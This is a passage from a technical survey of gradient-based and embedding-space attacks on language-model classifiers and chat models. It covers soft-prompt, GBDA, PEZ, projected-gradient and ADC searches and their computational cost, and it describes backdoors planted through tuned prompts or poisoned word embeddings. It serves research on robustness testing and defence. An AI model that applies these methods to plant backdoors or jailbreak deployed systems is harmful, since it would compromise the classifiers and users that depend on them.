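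*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) compared five update rules in attacks on chat models and found signed gradient descent the most stable. The other rules included plain gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each number in the soft prompt. The best rule for a classifier could be different, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues used Adam for WARP.

### Limiting how far a vector can move

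Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of their vectors because they wanted to measure the worst case. A limit matters more when the attacker changes the embeddings of the review itself. Without a limit, the attacker could change the embedding of "delightful" into that of "dreadful", and the original label would no longer be correct.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used such a limit. They joined all the embeddings of a text into one long vector $\mathbf{s}$ and added a perturbation $\mathbf{r}$ of length at most $\epsilon$. If the loss is close to linear over that distance, the best perturbation points straight along the gradient:

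$$\mathbf{r} = -\epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert_2}, \qquad \mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{s}} \log p(y \mid \mathbf{s}),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. This takes only one gradient computation. In the two-coordinate example, a single step of length 0.1 from $a$ down the gradient of $L$ gives a loss of −0.23, and the best point within that distance has a loss of −0.24. With a limit of 0.5, the single step gives −0.10, while the best point within reach has a loss of −0.96. For larger limits, the attacker therefore needs several small steps, returning to the permitted region whenever one goes outside it.

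Whether $\epsilon$ is large or small depends on the size of the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues used these perturbations to train a classifier. The classifier could have made them harmless by learning very large embeddings, so they rescaled the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An average IMDB review in their data had 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, so its joined vector had a length of roughly $\sqrt{239 \times 256} \approx 247$. They found that a limit of $\epsilon = 5$, about 2% of that length, worked well.

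The fast gradient sign method takes a single signed step, which limits the change in each number instead of the total length of the change. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) applies this method to the embeddings of a classifier's input text and leaves the embeddings of the developer's prompt unchanged, which is the reverse of tuning a soft prompt.

A small change in the vectors can cause a large change in what the model does. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found that unrestricted embedding attacks on language models essentially always succeeded. The successful vectors had almost the same length and direction as the ones they started from, so limiting either would have done little to control the attack's strength. The researchers instead limited how many numbers in each vector the attacker could change and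 ignored very small gradients.

They explain these restrictions by how much information a vector and a token can hold. A vector of 768 numbers stored with 16 bits each holds 12,288 bits, while a choice among 50,000 tokens holds about 16. A model may not respond to most of the extra bits, but they still give an attacker many small adjustments to try.

### One shift for every token

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, tested a much more restricted attack, in which one vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is added to the embedding of every token in every text. The design deals with the fact that texts have different lengths: a sentence of 10 tokens and one of 50 get the same shift at each position. The attacker raises the average loss for the correct labels:

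$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, f(\mathbf{e}_{i,1}+\boldsymbol{\delta}, \dots, \mathbf{e}_{i,m_i}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert_2 \le \epsilon.$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of tokens in text $i$. The algorithm starts with $\boldsymbol{\delta} = 0$ and goes through the training texts in batches of 32. For each batch it moves $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the direction that increases the loss, then shortens $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ if it is longer than $\epsilon$. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign in one version of the step, which would lower the loss instead.)

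Gao and Oates attacked BERT classifiers and measured accuracy on texts they had not used to find the shift. One task was to classify the sentiment of film-review excerpts, and another was to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question.

| Maximum length of the shift | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 91.6% |
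| 0.10 | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| 0.15 | 70.4% | 84.4% |
| 0.20 | 58.5% | 49.9% |

All of these shifts were much shorter than an average token embedding. Even with the largest shift, tokens in the sentiment experiment kept an average of about 84% of their five nearest neighbours in embedding space.

The shift lowered accuracy because of its direction. A random vector of length 0.2 left accuracy at 93.1% on sentiment and 91.5% on question answering. Miyato and colleagues explain that, in general, a random vector in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient. With 768 dimensions, its first-order effect is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 4%, of the effect of a vector of the same length along the gradient.

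It is more surprising that one direction works for so many different tokens and texts. This may be partly because the shift pushes every text towards the same class. A classifier that gives every text the same label gets about 50% accuracy on a balanced two-class task, which is close to the lowest accuracy in the table. Gao and Oates don't report errors by class, so their results can't confirm this.

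They also tried tuning a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. Making all these vectors the same would reproduce the shared-vector attack, so the best possible per-token attack must be at least as strong on the texts used for tuning. But the attack they tuned was weaker on the test texts, and accuracy on question answering fell only to 90.8%. Rare tokens appear in few training texts, so their vectors probably got too few updates, whereas every token in every text helps to tune a shared vector.

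Training the shared vector also took little data. With a limit of 0.15 and a different optimiser, a vector trained on a tenth of the training data reduced sentiment accuracy to 66.3%. Larger shares reduced it to between 58.8% and 66.3%, but the attack did not grow steadily stronger with more data. All these accuracies are below the 70.4% in the table for the same limit, so the main experiment had not found the most damaging shift.

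### Who can deliver the vectors?

An attacker cannot enter a vector through an ordinary text interface. Miyato and colleagues assumed that an adversary could not access the embedding layer, so they did not present their training method as a defence.

Someone with the classifier's weights can insert any vectors they like into its input on their own computer. Schwinn and colleagues treat this as a real threat for open chat models, because the person running the model may want the text it produces. It is much less of a threat for a classifier. If a spammer makes a private copy of a spam filter accept an email, the recipient's filter still receives the original text. The spammer could also have changed the private copy's answer directly.

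Some servers do accept vectors from users. vLLM, an open-source model server, accepts them if the operator switches on an option. Its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* warns, "Only enable this flag for trusted users!", because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. The option would also let a user send a soft prompt. These servers mainly run models that generate text, which developers can also prompt to classify.

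Operators have ordinary reasons to accept vectors. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions systems that have already computed them, such as an encoder for images and text. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* lists privacy and the reuse of stored embeddings, and describes an intermediate server that converts text into vectors and passes them on. If that server accepted only text from users, the vectors reaching the model would all come from real tokens. An operator could also reject any vector that isn't in the embedding table, but this would block vectors computed from images too.

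An attacker could also supply a soft prompt as a file. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that a company could serve many customers with one copy of a language model and a small set of tuned vectors for each task. For 1,000 two-class tasks with ten prompt vectors each, the company would store about 12 million extra numbers, compared with 355 billion for 1,000 full copies of RoBERTa. Anyone who could replace one of those files would control the classifier for that task.

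A prompt that made every answer wrong would soon be noticed, so an attacker would more likely want a backdoor, a prompt that works normally until a particular phrase appears. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who sends a few labelled texts to a dishonest service and pays it to tune a prompt. The service trains on two losses at once, one for the correct labels on normal texts and one for the attacker's label on texts with a trigger added. It then returns the compromised model. The attacker can later use the backdoor through an ordinary text box, because the trigger consists of real tokens.

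An attacker who can alter the classifier before other people download it has an even simpler option, which is to replace the embedding of one rare word with a tuned vector. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) did this in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, using a word such as "cf". The attacker can then feed the vector to the classifier by typing the word. In the two-coordinate example, this would be like changing the embedding of $p$ from $(0.4, 2)$ to $(-0.1, 2)$, which turns a useless token into the best possible one.

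Yang and colleagues tuned the vector by gradient descent and rescaled it after each step to the original embedding's length. When they added the rare word to texts outside the target class, a BERT sentiment classifier assigned 8.96% of them to that class with the original embedding and 100% with the new one. Accuracy on normal texts stayed at 92.55%, since a text without the word never uses the altered embedding. The attack worked equally well when they tuned the vector on general text from Wikipedia, without any film reviews.

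Yang and colleagues also suggest adding each rare word in the vocabulary to a small set of test texts and checking whether any word makes the classifier put them all in one class. This should find most altered words, but not a backdoor that needs a combination of words. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defences built around the form and position of trigger words may not apply when an attack enters through the embeddings.

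### Testing a classifier that accepts only text

A successful soft prompt is a threat to a classifier only if someone can input vectors directly. The attack can still serve as a worst-case test, because if no set of ten free vectors can change the classifier's answer on a review, no ten-token trigger in the same place can either.

A successful soft prompt doesn't imply that a prompt made of real tokens would also succeed. Suppose the classifier in the two-coordinate example changes its answer only when the loss falls below −1.8. A free vector can reach −2.1, but the best token reaches only −1.5, so a soft prompt would succeed where every token fails. A failed soft prompt doesn't prove the classifier is safe either, because gradient descent may have missed a better point.

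The guarantee can fail when the vectors are constrained. Within a distance of 0.5 from $a$, the lowest possible loss is −0.96, but token $q$, at a distance of 1, has a loss of −1.5. A classifier could therefore resist every small perturbation of its embeddings and still be fooled by an ordinary word substitution.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue for testing models under more stress than they should meet in use. Tests that use only text can miss the inputs that cause the worst behaviour. The researchers compared attacks on 65 versions of one language model, which they had trained to suppress certain knowledge. Versions more vulnerable to attacks on their embeddings also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, though the correlations were weaker for a separate text attack that most of the team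 had not seen. An embedding attack may therefore help to rank classifiers by their vulnerability to triggers, but these experiments are only indirect evidence for sentiment or spam classifiers because they tested a model that answers questions.

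## Can a continuous search end in real words?

After tuning a soft prompt against a text-only classifier, an attacker can project each vector onto the nearest token embedding, but this often ruins the attack. In the two-coordinate example, the loss is lowest at $(-0.1, 2)$, where it equals −2.1. The nearest token, $p = (0.4, 2)$, is only 0.5 away but has a loss of 0.4, which is worse than the loss of 0 at the arbitrary starting token $a = (0,0)$. The best token, $q = (0,1)$, has a loss of −1.5 but is about twice as far from the minimum as $p$.

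Here, a point closer to the minimum can have a higher loss. Moving 0.5 from the minimum along the first coordinate adds 2.5 to the loss, while moving 1 along the second adds only 0.5.

A search over mixtures has a similar problem. It can't reach $(-0.1, 2)$, because $p$ is the only token with a second coordinate as high as 2, and mixing in any other token lowers it. The best mixture is 68% $p$ and 32% $r = (-1, 0)$, with no weight on $q$, and its loss is −1.87. $p$ and $r$ are the two worst tokens in the vocabulary, but their first coordinates have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the mixture.

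| Search | Lowest loss | Token after conversion | Loss of that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free vector | −2.1 | $p$ (nearest) | 0.4 |
| Mixture | −1.87 | $p$ (largest weight) | 0.4 |
| Tokens only | −1.5 | $q$ | −1.5 |

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in attacks that used mixtures of tokens against chat models. The optimised mixtures usually spread their weight over many tokens, so keeping only the token with the most weight changed the input greatly and raised the loss sharply.

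### How wide is the gap in real models?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, studied the gap between tuned vectors and real tokens in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tuned a single vector to keep a model from finishing its reasoning, and it worked on all 50 maths problems in a first test. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before tuning. They concluded that the distance from the vector to the token's embedding (the projection error) is often larger than the change the attack can tolerate.

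They then tried to make the attack more tolerant of error by adding random noise to the vector at every training step. Training still converged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times that of the numbers in the model's embedding table, but the attack still failed after projection. A likely explanation is that the direction of the error matters as well as its size. Random noise in so many dimensions would hardly affect the few directions that matter to the loss, whereas projection would undo the change that the tuning made.

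Projecting the vector every 300 steps during training didn't help either. The loss jumped at each projection and then recovered, but the jumps didn't shrink. Other measures of distance also failed. Zhang and colleagues then gave up on projection and wrote the vector into the model's embedding table as a backdoor, much as Yang and colleagues had done with BERT.

Their result may overstate the difficulty for classifiers, because trapping a model in thousands of tokens of reasoning is probably harder than changing one label. It also concerns only the nearest token, and some other token might have worked, as $q$ does in the example.

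A tightly limited perturbation fails for the opposite reason. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the embeddings of a text's own words in Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. They took one gradient step, limited the total length of the change to 0.1, and matched each changed vector to the token with the most similar direction. In all six of their tasks, which included news classification and natural language inference, every vector mapped back to its original token. On the news task, the original token's cosine similarity to the changed vector was at least 0.078 higher than any other token's.

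Small changes of this kind can still lower a model's performance. Liu and colleagues tested a model they had trained on the six tasks in turn, using four kinds of embedding perturbation and one attack on the text itself. Its average score fell from 55.21 without an attack to 37.47 across the five attacks. But an attacker who converts such a perturbation to tokens may get the original text back. In the two-coordinate example, the best point within 0.5 of $a$ has a loss of −0.96, but the nearest token to it is still $a$, which has a loss of 0.

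An unconstrained vector can end up too far from any useful token, and a tightly constrained one may never move far enough to reach a different token. The more successful methods use real tokens during the search instead of only converting the vector at the end.

### GBDA: sampling tokens during the search

GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack of Guo and colleagues, searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. At each position, the softmax of a row of scores $\Theta_i$ gives the probability of choosing each token. GBDA adjusts these scores to minimize the average loss of the sampled texts.

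This differs from minimising the loss of the average embedding. In the two-coordinate example, the mixture of 68% $p$ and 32% $r$ has a loss of −1.87, but an attacker who sampled tokens with those probabilities would get an average loss of nearly 3. The average loss is lowest when $q$ has a probability of 1, so an attacker who could minimise it directly would find the best token.

The obstacle is that choosing a token at random has no useful gradient. GBDA approximates the choice with the Gumbel-softmax, a randomised version of the softmax:

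$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}.$$

Here each $g_{ij}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise added, the token with the highest score is a sample from the softmax of $\Theta_i$. The temperature $T$ controls how close the mix of tokens is to a single token. If three tokens have noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at $T = 1$, but 98%, 2% and almost 0% at $T = 0.25$. At a low temperature, the classifier receives something close to a real token, and the attacker can still compute a gradient.

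The search runs as follows:

1. Give the original token at each position a starting score of 12 or 15, and every other token a score of 0.
2. Draw ten sets of noise and compute the weights for each.
3. Run the classifier on the weighted averages of the embeddings and compute the loss.
4. Update the scores by gradient descent, and repeat from step 2 for 100 rounds.
5. Sample real texts from the final probabilities until the classifier gets one wrong, or until 100 samples have failed.

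With a vocabulary of 50,000, a starting score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 76%, and a score of 15 gives it about 98%, so the search starts close to the original text and changes words in it. An attacker could use the same method to find a trigger by adding new positions and keeping the original tokens fixed.

Some implementations lower the temperature during the search, so it starts with smooth mixtures and ends near real tokens. Guo and colleagues don't describe such a schedule. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) tried GBDA with and without an annealing scheme, which changes a setting gradually. They took the scheme from other researchers.

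GBDA's loss also has two terms for the quality of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{margin}}\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{NLL}\big] + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \text{BERTScore}\big].$$

The first term is the margin loss. The second is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. The third is high when the new text differs in meaning from the original, as measured by BERTScore. BERTScore compares the tokens' vectors in context to match each original token with the most similar token in the new text. The second and third terms accept mixtures as input, so gradient descent can handle all three together. When Guo and colleagues left out the second term, which measures fluency, the attack on a news item produced fragments such as "accessrage".

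### What GBDA achieved against classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, and compared it with BERT-Attack, a black-box attack that uses a language model to suggest replacement words. GBDA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.5%, while BERT-Attack reduced it to 10.6%. In a transfer version, they optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, an older language model they had trained on the same task, and then tried up to 1,000 sampled texts on BERT.

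| Attack on BERT, AG News | Accuracy after attack | Access used | Average queries | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, white-box | 2.5% | BERT's gradients | not given (at most 100 samples) | 0.82 |
| GBDA, transfer | 8.8% | GPT-2's gradients, BERT's labels | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | BERT's confidence scores | 213 | 0.63 |

All three attacks targeted a BERT classifier from the same public library, with 95.1% accuracy before the attack (one passage of the paper gives 94.2%), and Guo and colleagues used one similarity measure throughout. But the 2.5% figure depends on gradients from the model under attack, which BERT-Attack never used, so it isn't evidence that a continuous search beats a discrete one with the same information.

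The transfer version is a closer match because it used only BERT's labels, although it needed a second classifier trained on the same kind of data. Its lead on AG News is 1.8 percentage points, which could well be due to chance if both figures come from 1,000 texts. The pattern was similar on IMDB film reviews, where accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0% with the white-box attack, 8.5% with the transfer version and 11.4% with BERT-Attack.

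Some successful attacks may not have caused classifier errors. In one example, GBDA changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers" and "PC Market" to "PC Index", and the classifier changed its label from science to business. A reader might well agree with the new label. In an inference example, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", which removed the contradiction the classifier had correctly found. A similarity score averages over the whole text, so it can stay high when one decisive word changes.

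Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got weaker results when they compared GBDA with their own attack in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* They treated GBDA as an attack that sees only labels, and it succeeded on 77.66% of correctly classified AG News items against BERT, whereas Guo and colleagues' transfer result implies a rate of about 91%. On short film-review excerpts, its success rate was only 57.19%. The two teams used different copies of BERT and probably different settings, so it's hard to say which team's results are more typical.

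Even when a search ends in real tokens, the tokenizer may split the resulting text into different ones. For example, GBDA might choose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer might split that word into "juic" and "y". The classifier would then receive different embeddings from those used in the search. Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed this way, and they measured all their results after converting the samples to text and tokenizing them again. Any method that outputs tokens needs this check, including the discrete searches.

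### PEZ: taking the gradient at a real token

PEZ, introduced by Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, tunes free vectors but always measures the gradient at real tokens. Each step has three parts:

1. Find the nearest token embedding to each vector in the soft prompt $P$, and call the result $P'$.
2. Run the model with $P'$ and compute the gradient there.
3. Use that gradient to move $P$, not $P'$.

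After the last step, PEZ projects $P$ onto tokens and returns them. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights also works better than rounding them after every step.

The two-coordinate example shows what the background copy adds. Suppose the search starts at $p = (0.4, 2)$ with a step size of 0.05. The gradient at $p$ is $(10, 0)$, so the first step leads to $(-0.1, 2)$, which is the continuous minimum. Ordinary soft prompt tuning stops there because the gradient is zero, and the final projection returns $p$. A method that projects after every step also returns to $p$ and repeats the same move forever. PEZ takes the gradient at $p$ again, since $p$ is still the nearest token, and moves on to $(-0.6, 2)$ and then $(-1.1, 2)$, where the nearest token is $q$, the best one available.

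PEZ doesn't stay at $q$, though, because the slope there isn't zero. The vector keeps drifting, and within three more steps the nearest token is $p$ again. An attacker should therefore save the best tokens found so far, as with GCG.

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on prompts meant to help the classifier, not attack it. On film-review excerpts, GPT-2 Large was 80.84% accurate with only a fixed template, 88.12% with the best PEZ setting and 93.35% with a soft prompt, so PEZ's tokens kept a little over half of the soft prompt's benefit. On AG News with two training examples per class, the accuracies were 58.34%, 70.93% and 74.92%, so the tokens kept about three quarters. The share might be larger or smaller for an attack.

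PEZ had only a small advantage over methods that project after every step. Two such methods reached 87.56% and 88.33% on the film reviews, about the same as PEZ. On AG News with more training data, PEZ was about two percentage points ahead of competing methods. Wen and colleagues' main criticism of methods that project after every step is that they get stuck when tokens are far apart and the step size is too small, which makes them hard to tune.

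### Pushing mixtures towards single tokens

A mixture with 99% of its weight on one token changes little when the attacker drops the other tokens. Two methods developed on chat models therefore force the weights to concentrate during the search.

Geisler and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the result onto the nearest valid point. Suppose a position has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three tokens, and a gradient step changes them to 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. These weights are invalid because one is negative and they add up to 1.2. The projection subtracts the same amount from every weight (here 0.15) and sets anything negative to zero, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Unlike the softmax, the projection can remove a token from the mixture completely.

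A second projection limits how spread out the weights are, using the Gini index:

$$S(\pi) = 1 - \sum_{j} \pi_j^2.$$

The index is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even mixture of many tokens. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 have an index of 0.375. If the limit is 0.18, the method pushes the weights away from an even split until they reach 0.9 and 0.1. The published pseudocode reverses the comparison with the limit, which would spread out weights that are already concentrated. Geisler and colleagues tighten the limit early in the search, then loosen and tighten it in cycles.

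At the end of every step, the search takes the token with the most weight at each position, measures the true loss of the resulting text and saves that text if it is the best so far. In one run, the search narrowed the options from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

This method worked far better than GBDA against chat models, but the Gini limit may not be the main reason. Adding the limit reduced the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with a standard error of about 0.01 on each figure, so the reduction could be due to chance. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to representing the mixture with weights that they adjust directly.

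Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for why that would matter. If the weights $z$ come from the softmax of some scores $w$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = z_k \Big( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} - \sum_j z_j \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} \Big).$$

Because of the factor $z_k$, a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient, however useful it would be. In GBDA with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a starting score of 12, each replacement token begins with a probability of about five in a million. GBDA's random noise sometimes raises the weight of such a token, and its optimiser enlarges small gradients, so the problem is probably less severe than the formula suggests. The problem doesn't arise when the search optimises the weights directly, and a token's weight can then rise from zero in a single step.

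Hu and colleagues' own method, adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), also adjusts the weights directly. It limits how many tokens may share a position, and tightens this limit as the attack improves:

1. Start with random weights over the whole vocabulary at each position.
2. Take a gradient step, with strong momentum (which carries over most of the previous movement) to help escape poor solutions.
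3. Count how many tokens of the desired output the model still predicts wrongly, and set $S = \exp(\text{count})$.
4. Keep the $S$ largest weights at each position, set the others to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
5. Test the text made of the heaviest token at each position, and stop if it works. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With ten wrong predictions, $S$ is about 22,000, which hardly restricts the search. With two, it is 7.4. With none, it is 1, so every position must hold a single token. When $S$ isn't a whole number, the positions get different limits. For example, with $S = 7.4$ and 20 positions, eight positions keep eight tokens and the other twelve keep seven. ADC had the highest success rate of the attacks compared on seven of the eight chat models tested.

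The counting rule doesn't work as well for a classifier, which has only one label to get wrong. $S$ would drop directly from 2.7 to 1 when the attack succeeded. An attacker could use the exponential of the loss instead. In the earlier film-review example, the loss for "negative" fell from about 4.0 to 0.34, so $S$ would fall from about 55 to 1.4. For a universal attack, the attacker could count how many texts in a batch the classifier still labels correctly. Hu and colleagues' experiments include neither version.

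Concentrating the weights doesn't guarantee a good token either. In the two-coordinate example, the best mixture already uses only two tokens, and reducing it to the heavier one gives $p$. It therefore helps to test real tokens throughout the search, as both methods do, because an earlier, less concentrated mixture may lead to a better text than the final one.

### Perturbing a text and decoding it

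The last group of methods attacks classifiers by changing the embeddings of the text's own words and turning the result into a new text. These methods choose the new words differently from naive projection.

Yuan and colleagues' attack, T-PGD, uses BERT itself as the decoder. As a masked language model, BERT has an output layer that predicts a word for each position from the vectors inside the network, and this layer can still reconstruct a sentence after someone has trained BERT as a classifier. The attacker works with a local BERT classifier and needs only labels from the target:

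1. Hide one random word of the text, to vary the starting point.
2. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
3. Run the local model up to a chosen layer, and let the output layer turn the vectors there into words.
4. If the new text is closer in meaning to the original than any earlier attempt, try it on the target classifier. Stop if the target gets it wrong, provided that the text is similar enough and contains no antonyms of the original words.
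5. Otherwise, use the local model's gradient to move the perturbation a small step, and return to step 3.

As in PEZ, the search continues from the perturbed vectors rather than the decoded words. Many small steps can add up until a word changes, even if each one alone would decode to the same text. The decoder also uses the whole sentence, so it can produce a word that fits the context, which a nearest-token rule can't do.

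The loss includes a term that rewards accurate reconstruction of the original text. Removing this term raised the success rate against BERT on film-review excerpts from 97.00% to 100%, but the similarity score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and grammatical errors increased. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random perturbations of the same size, the success rate was 47.48%. The gradient therefore roughly doubled the success rate, but decoding slightly perturbed vectors was enough to change the classifier's prediction for almost half of the texts.

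T-PGD also succeeded on 94.47% of AG News items and 93.96% of inference examples against BERT. These rates look less impressive given the human evaluation, in which judges gave the correct label to 92% of original film-review excerpts but only 68% of T-PGD's versions and 48% of BERT-Attack's. With two possible labels, 48% is no better than guessing. T-PGD preserved the meaning better than BERT-Attack, but perhaps a quarter of its altered reviews no longer clearly had their original sentiment.

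*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) restricts the choice of words before the search begins. It gives each word a short list of acceptable replacements, about 12 on average, which can include typos, synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and words that BERT represents similarly in context. For "experienced", the BERT candidates include "skilled" when the word is an adjective and "encountered" when it is a verb.

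The attacker then tunes a perturbation $\mathbf{r}$ of the embeddings to minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert_p + c \cdot g(x'),$$

where $g$ is a margin loss on the altered text $x'$ and $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful attack. After each gradient step, every word becomes the candidate nearest to its perturbed embedding. This is still nearest-token projection, but a poor match is less harmful when every option is an acceptable replacement. The penalty on the size of $\mathbf{r}$ leaves most words unchanged. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) pursues this more directly by penalising the sum of the lengths of the individual words' perturbations, which favours changing a few words a lot over changing every word a little.

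Against a BERT classifier that predicts the star rating of Yelp reviews, SemAttack succeeded on 97.6% of texts and changed 4.3% of the words, while HotFlip succeeded on 71.5% and changed 14.9%. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong rating at the opposite end of the scale, SemAttack succeeded on 93.8% of texts and HotFlip on 24.0%. The gap was smaller for inference on sentence pairs, where SemAttack succeeded on 92.6% and HotFlip on 83.3% when any wrong label counted.

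Both attacks had full access to the same classifiers but used different word lists, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the continuous search from that of the lists. The choice of list clearly mattered on the Yelp reviews, where SemAttack succeeded on 42.4% of texts with typos alone, 84.6% with synonyms alone and 91.3% with BERT's suggestions alone.

People gave the correct rating to 93.9% of a sample of Yelp reviews altered by SemAttack, compared with 95.6% of the originals. But they could choose only between the true rating and the wrong one the attack was aiming for, which was usually the opposite extreme. The test would have missed a change of wording that turned a one-star review into a two-star review.

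## How much computation does each kind of search need?

A step of soft prompt tuning runs the classifier forward once and backward once, while a step of GCG can run it forward hundreds of times. Researchers therefore compare the searches by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications.

### The cost of one step

The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOPs per token in a forward pass, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much. For an input of $n$ tokens,

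$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2Nn, \qquad C_{\text{backward}} \approx 4Nn.$$

$N$ excludes the embedding table, since looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. The estimate also omits the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, which take more computation in longer texts. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) gives a formula that includes them for encoders such as BERT. For the standard BERT model, which has 12 layers and about 85 million parameters outside the embedding table, attention adds about 2% to the computation in a forward pass at 100 tokens and 11% at 512.

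The last layer of a classifier takes very little computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts $2d$ FLOPs per text for a layer that turns a vector of $d$ numbers into one score. A model that generates text has to score its whole vocabulary, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving out embedding parameters and their FLOPs biases estimates for small models. This omission matters less for a classifier, which has only a few classes to score.

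Suppose a classifier has $N = 10^9$ parameters, and the review and trigger together have 100 tokens. A forward pass costs $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs and a backward pass $4 \times 10^{11}$, so one step of soft prompt tuning costs $6 \times 10^{11}$. A GCG step that tests 512 swaps needs the same two passes for the gradient, then 512 more forward passes:

$$6 \times 10^{11} + 512 \times 2 \times 10^{11} \approx 1.03 \times 10^{14}.$$

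That is some 170 times the cost of the soft prompt step. More than 99% of it goes on testing swaps, so the gradient is almost free by comparison. The same arithmetic gives the cost of a step in other searches:

| Search | Passes per step | FLOPs per step | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, PEZ or greedy HotFlip | 1 forward, 1 backward | $6 \times 10^{11}$ | 1 |
| Projected gradient descent or ADC | 2 forward, 1 backward | $8 \times 10^{11}$ | 1.3 |
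| GBDA with ten samples | 10 forward, 10 backward | $6 \times 10^{12}$ | 10 |
| GCG testing 128 swaps | 129 forward, 1 backward | $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 44 |
| GCG testing 512 swaps | 513 forward, 1 backward | $1.03 \times 10^{14}$ | 172 |

Projected gradient descent and ADC need a second forward pass because they test a text made of real tokens at every step.

The figure of $4N$ for the backward pass is probably too high for an attacker. It comes from training, where the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the vectors passing between layers, at about $2N$ FLOPs per token each. An attacker doesn't change the weights, so only the second set of gradients is needed. A soft prompt step would then take about $4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, and the GCG step would take roughly 260 times as many.

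Both searches can take less computation on a model that processes text from left to right. If the trigger comes after the review, the attacker can process the review once, store the results and recompute only the trigger in later steps. This saves a similar share of the computation in both searches, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Storing results this way doesn't work with BERT, because changing the trigger also changes the vectors for the words before it.

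### Why a cheap step can belong to an expensive attack

The cost of a step says little about the cost of a successful attack, which also depends on how many steps the search takes and how often it works:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{steps per attempt} \times \text{FLOPs per step}}{\text{success rate}}.$$

Lester and colleagues tuned their soft prompts for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 texts. On the billion-parameter classifier, with 100 tokens per text, this would take $5.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. A GCG run of 500 steps on a single review would take $5.2 \times 10^{16}$, about a tenth as much, even though each GCG step needs far more computation. But a soft prompt tuned on many reviews can work on new ones without further search. If the attacker used it on 1,000 reviews, the computation per review would fall to $5.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, while GCG would have to start again for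 each review. A soft-prompt attack might also need far fewer than 30,000 steps.

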